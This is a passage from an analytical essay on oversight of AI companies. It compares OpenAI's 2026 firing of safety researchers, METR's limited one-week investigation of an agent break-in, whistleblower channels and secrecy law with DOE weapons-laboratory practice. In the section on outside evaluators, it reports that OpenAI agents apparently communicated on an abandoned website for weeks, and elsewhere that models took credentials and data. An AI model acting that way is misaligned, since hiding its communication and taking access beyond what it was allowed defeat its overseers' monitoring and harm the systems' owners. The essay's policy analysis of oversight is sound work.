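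On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not disclose the specific violations.

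Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies partly on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the inquiry began after a September news article about Astra's design. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly found that they had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

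The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and deny being the source of the article. They describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and answered that "talking to METR was my job". Wang was told the problem was access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and IT had not finished removing it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up.

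Greenblatt's role makes the case harder to judge. He was one of three outside investigators who worked on the Hugging Face case at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In DOE's terms, he had a need to know about the incident, but that alone would not entitle him to details of Astra's design. Korbak's job could have included discussing the incident with him, but discussing the design would have broken the rules. The public does not know what the messages contained or exactly when the researchers sent them.

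Deleted messages don't show whether someone leaked secrets, because a leaker would want to destroy the evidence but many people routinely delete private chats. The timing is also ambiguous, since a company might investigate its safety staff after a leak either to silence them or because they knew the leaked information.

OpenAI's treatment of other staff who broke the same rules would be better evidence. A safety researcher fired for keeping unneeded access to an email account would have a much stronger complaint if OpenAI usually gave staff a warning for it, and a weaker one if it also fired salespeople for it. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. No one has shown whether employees reported fewer concerns after October either, so the chilling effect that the researchers described is plausible but unmeasured.

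If Wang's account is right, an automatic expiry date would have ended the email access when the recruiting did.

Aschenbrenner's case shows that a supporter of strict secrecy can still disagree with an employer about what is secret. OpenAI fired him and another researcher in 2024 for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. He disputed the allegation and said the document he had shared with three outside researchers was a harmless brainstorming paper, according to Free Press Journal.

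### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator with access to several compartments could find a danger that no single team would notice. The evaluator's usefulness depends on who decides what they may examine. METR's investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and focused on events between 7 and 13 July. Blumenthal's letter cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data covering only one week.

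Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI agents that had used it to communicate for weeks. Investigators limited to one week could easily miss activity on that scale.

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This assurance is useful, but it covers only redactions, and evaluators can still miss something important in records they never saw. They should therefore also publish a list of the data they asked for but did not get.

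Federal law entitles the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to prompt access to facilities, staff and information at DOE's defense nuclear sites, although DOE may turn away someone who lacks the right clearance or need to know. Congress strengthened the law after DOE issued an order in 2018 that the board considered too restrictive. METR could complain about a restriction, but it had no comparable law to rely on.

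Blumenthal has proposed mandatory audits in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As introduced in 2025, the bill would put DOE in charge of evaluating advanced AI systems. DOE has extensive experience handling secret information, but its record at Los Alamos suggests that auditors would need to check DOE's security too.

### Reporting channels and inspectors

Employees may see a problem long before an evaluator arrives. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a House letter described by Constantin. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The warning reached the people in charge, so compartments were not the obstacle, and the employees needed someone outside the chain of command who could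 act on it.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a promise would protect whistleblowers whose earlier warnings had been ignored, but it would also let an employee decide whether a secret was important enough to publish.

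Confidential channels avoid most of this risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. An employee who takes a concern to METR may therefore have less protection than one who takes it to a government office with no AI specialists.

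The weapons laboratories have more established routes for reporting concerns. Anyone who suspects wrongdoing can contact DOE's inspector general, as the anonymous caller did in the Los Alamos document-review case. The inspector general has a legal right to DOE's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. Cleared inspectors can compare what happened in different compartments without making the information public.

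| Who is checking | Access at the weapons laboratories | Access at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Eligible for classified data from the day they take office, if they need to know it | Can ask questions by letter; a committee can issue a subpoena |
| Inspector general | Legal right to DOE records | No equivalent government office inside the company |
| Outside safety body | The safety board's access is set in law | Usually negotiated with the company |
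| Worried employee | Inspector general, Congress and other official channels | Company channels and some government offices |

Congress has had trouble getting answers from AI companies. In August 2026, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, and his office later published follow-up letters complaining that neither company had provided the information he requested. In the follow-up to OpenAI, Casar listed questions the company had not answered, including what had happened to the credentials and data its models took.

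In late October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI another 11 sets of questions, some about the dismissals. These letters create public pressure but, unlike a subpoena, do not compel a reply. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

Giving inspectors access does not guarantee that security will improve. DOE's inspector general and GAO reported security problems at the weapons laboratories for decades before the 1999 inquiry, yet many of the problems remained. Inspectors at an AI company could read logs and interview staff in every compartment, but like embedded evaluators, they would rarely need permission to copy weights.

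### Whether legal force matters

Criminal law protects both nuclear secrets and company secrets from deliberate theft, so the difference between them is smaller than people sometimes suggest when they say company secrets rest on contracts. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

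| Question | Restricted Data | Company secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey? | Anyone who has the data | People who signed a contract; trade secret law also covers others who obtain a secret improperly |
| What is the maximum prison term? | Life, if the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country | 15 years, if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government |
| Who can act against violations? | Prosecutors, and DOE through civil penalties on contractors | Prosecutors, and the company through dismissal or a lawsuit |
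| When does protection end? | When the government declassifies the data | When a trade secret becomes generally known, though some contract duties may continue |

The rules on Restricted Data reach much further than trade secret law. In 1979, the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no clearance and had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information. An AI company could hardly use a trade secret claim to stop a journalist who had worked out its training method from public papers.

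Penalties under the Atomic Energy Act also depend heavily on intent, so the life sentence is a poor guide to how the law treats a well-meaning scientist who says too much. A current or former laboratory employee who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, without intending to help a foreign country or having reason to expect harm, faces a fine of up to $12,500 under one section of the act. Other laws may add penalties, and the employee would probably lose their clearance.

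Legal restrictions probably matter less for protecting weights than locked ports and limits on outgoing data, because a company can physically prevent most copying. They matter more for algorithmic secrets. A researcher who moves between AI companies takes everything they remember, and California law generally prevents the first company from banning the move. The researcher may use general skills but not trade secrets, and the line between them is often unclear. If an algorithmic secret were Restricted Data, the researcher could not share it with uncleared colleagues at any company.

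Trade secret law also gives companies a reason, largely unrelated to spying, to restrict information. A company that doesn't take reasonable measures to keep information secret risks losing legal protection for it. An executive may therefore follow a lawyer's advice to limit contact with outside researchers, even if the security team sees little danger.

Both systems leave some room for reporting misconduct. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, although an outsider may never learn when they do. Federal trade secret law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. That protection may not cover an employee who tells METR about a model that is dangerous but legal.
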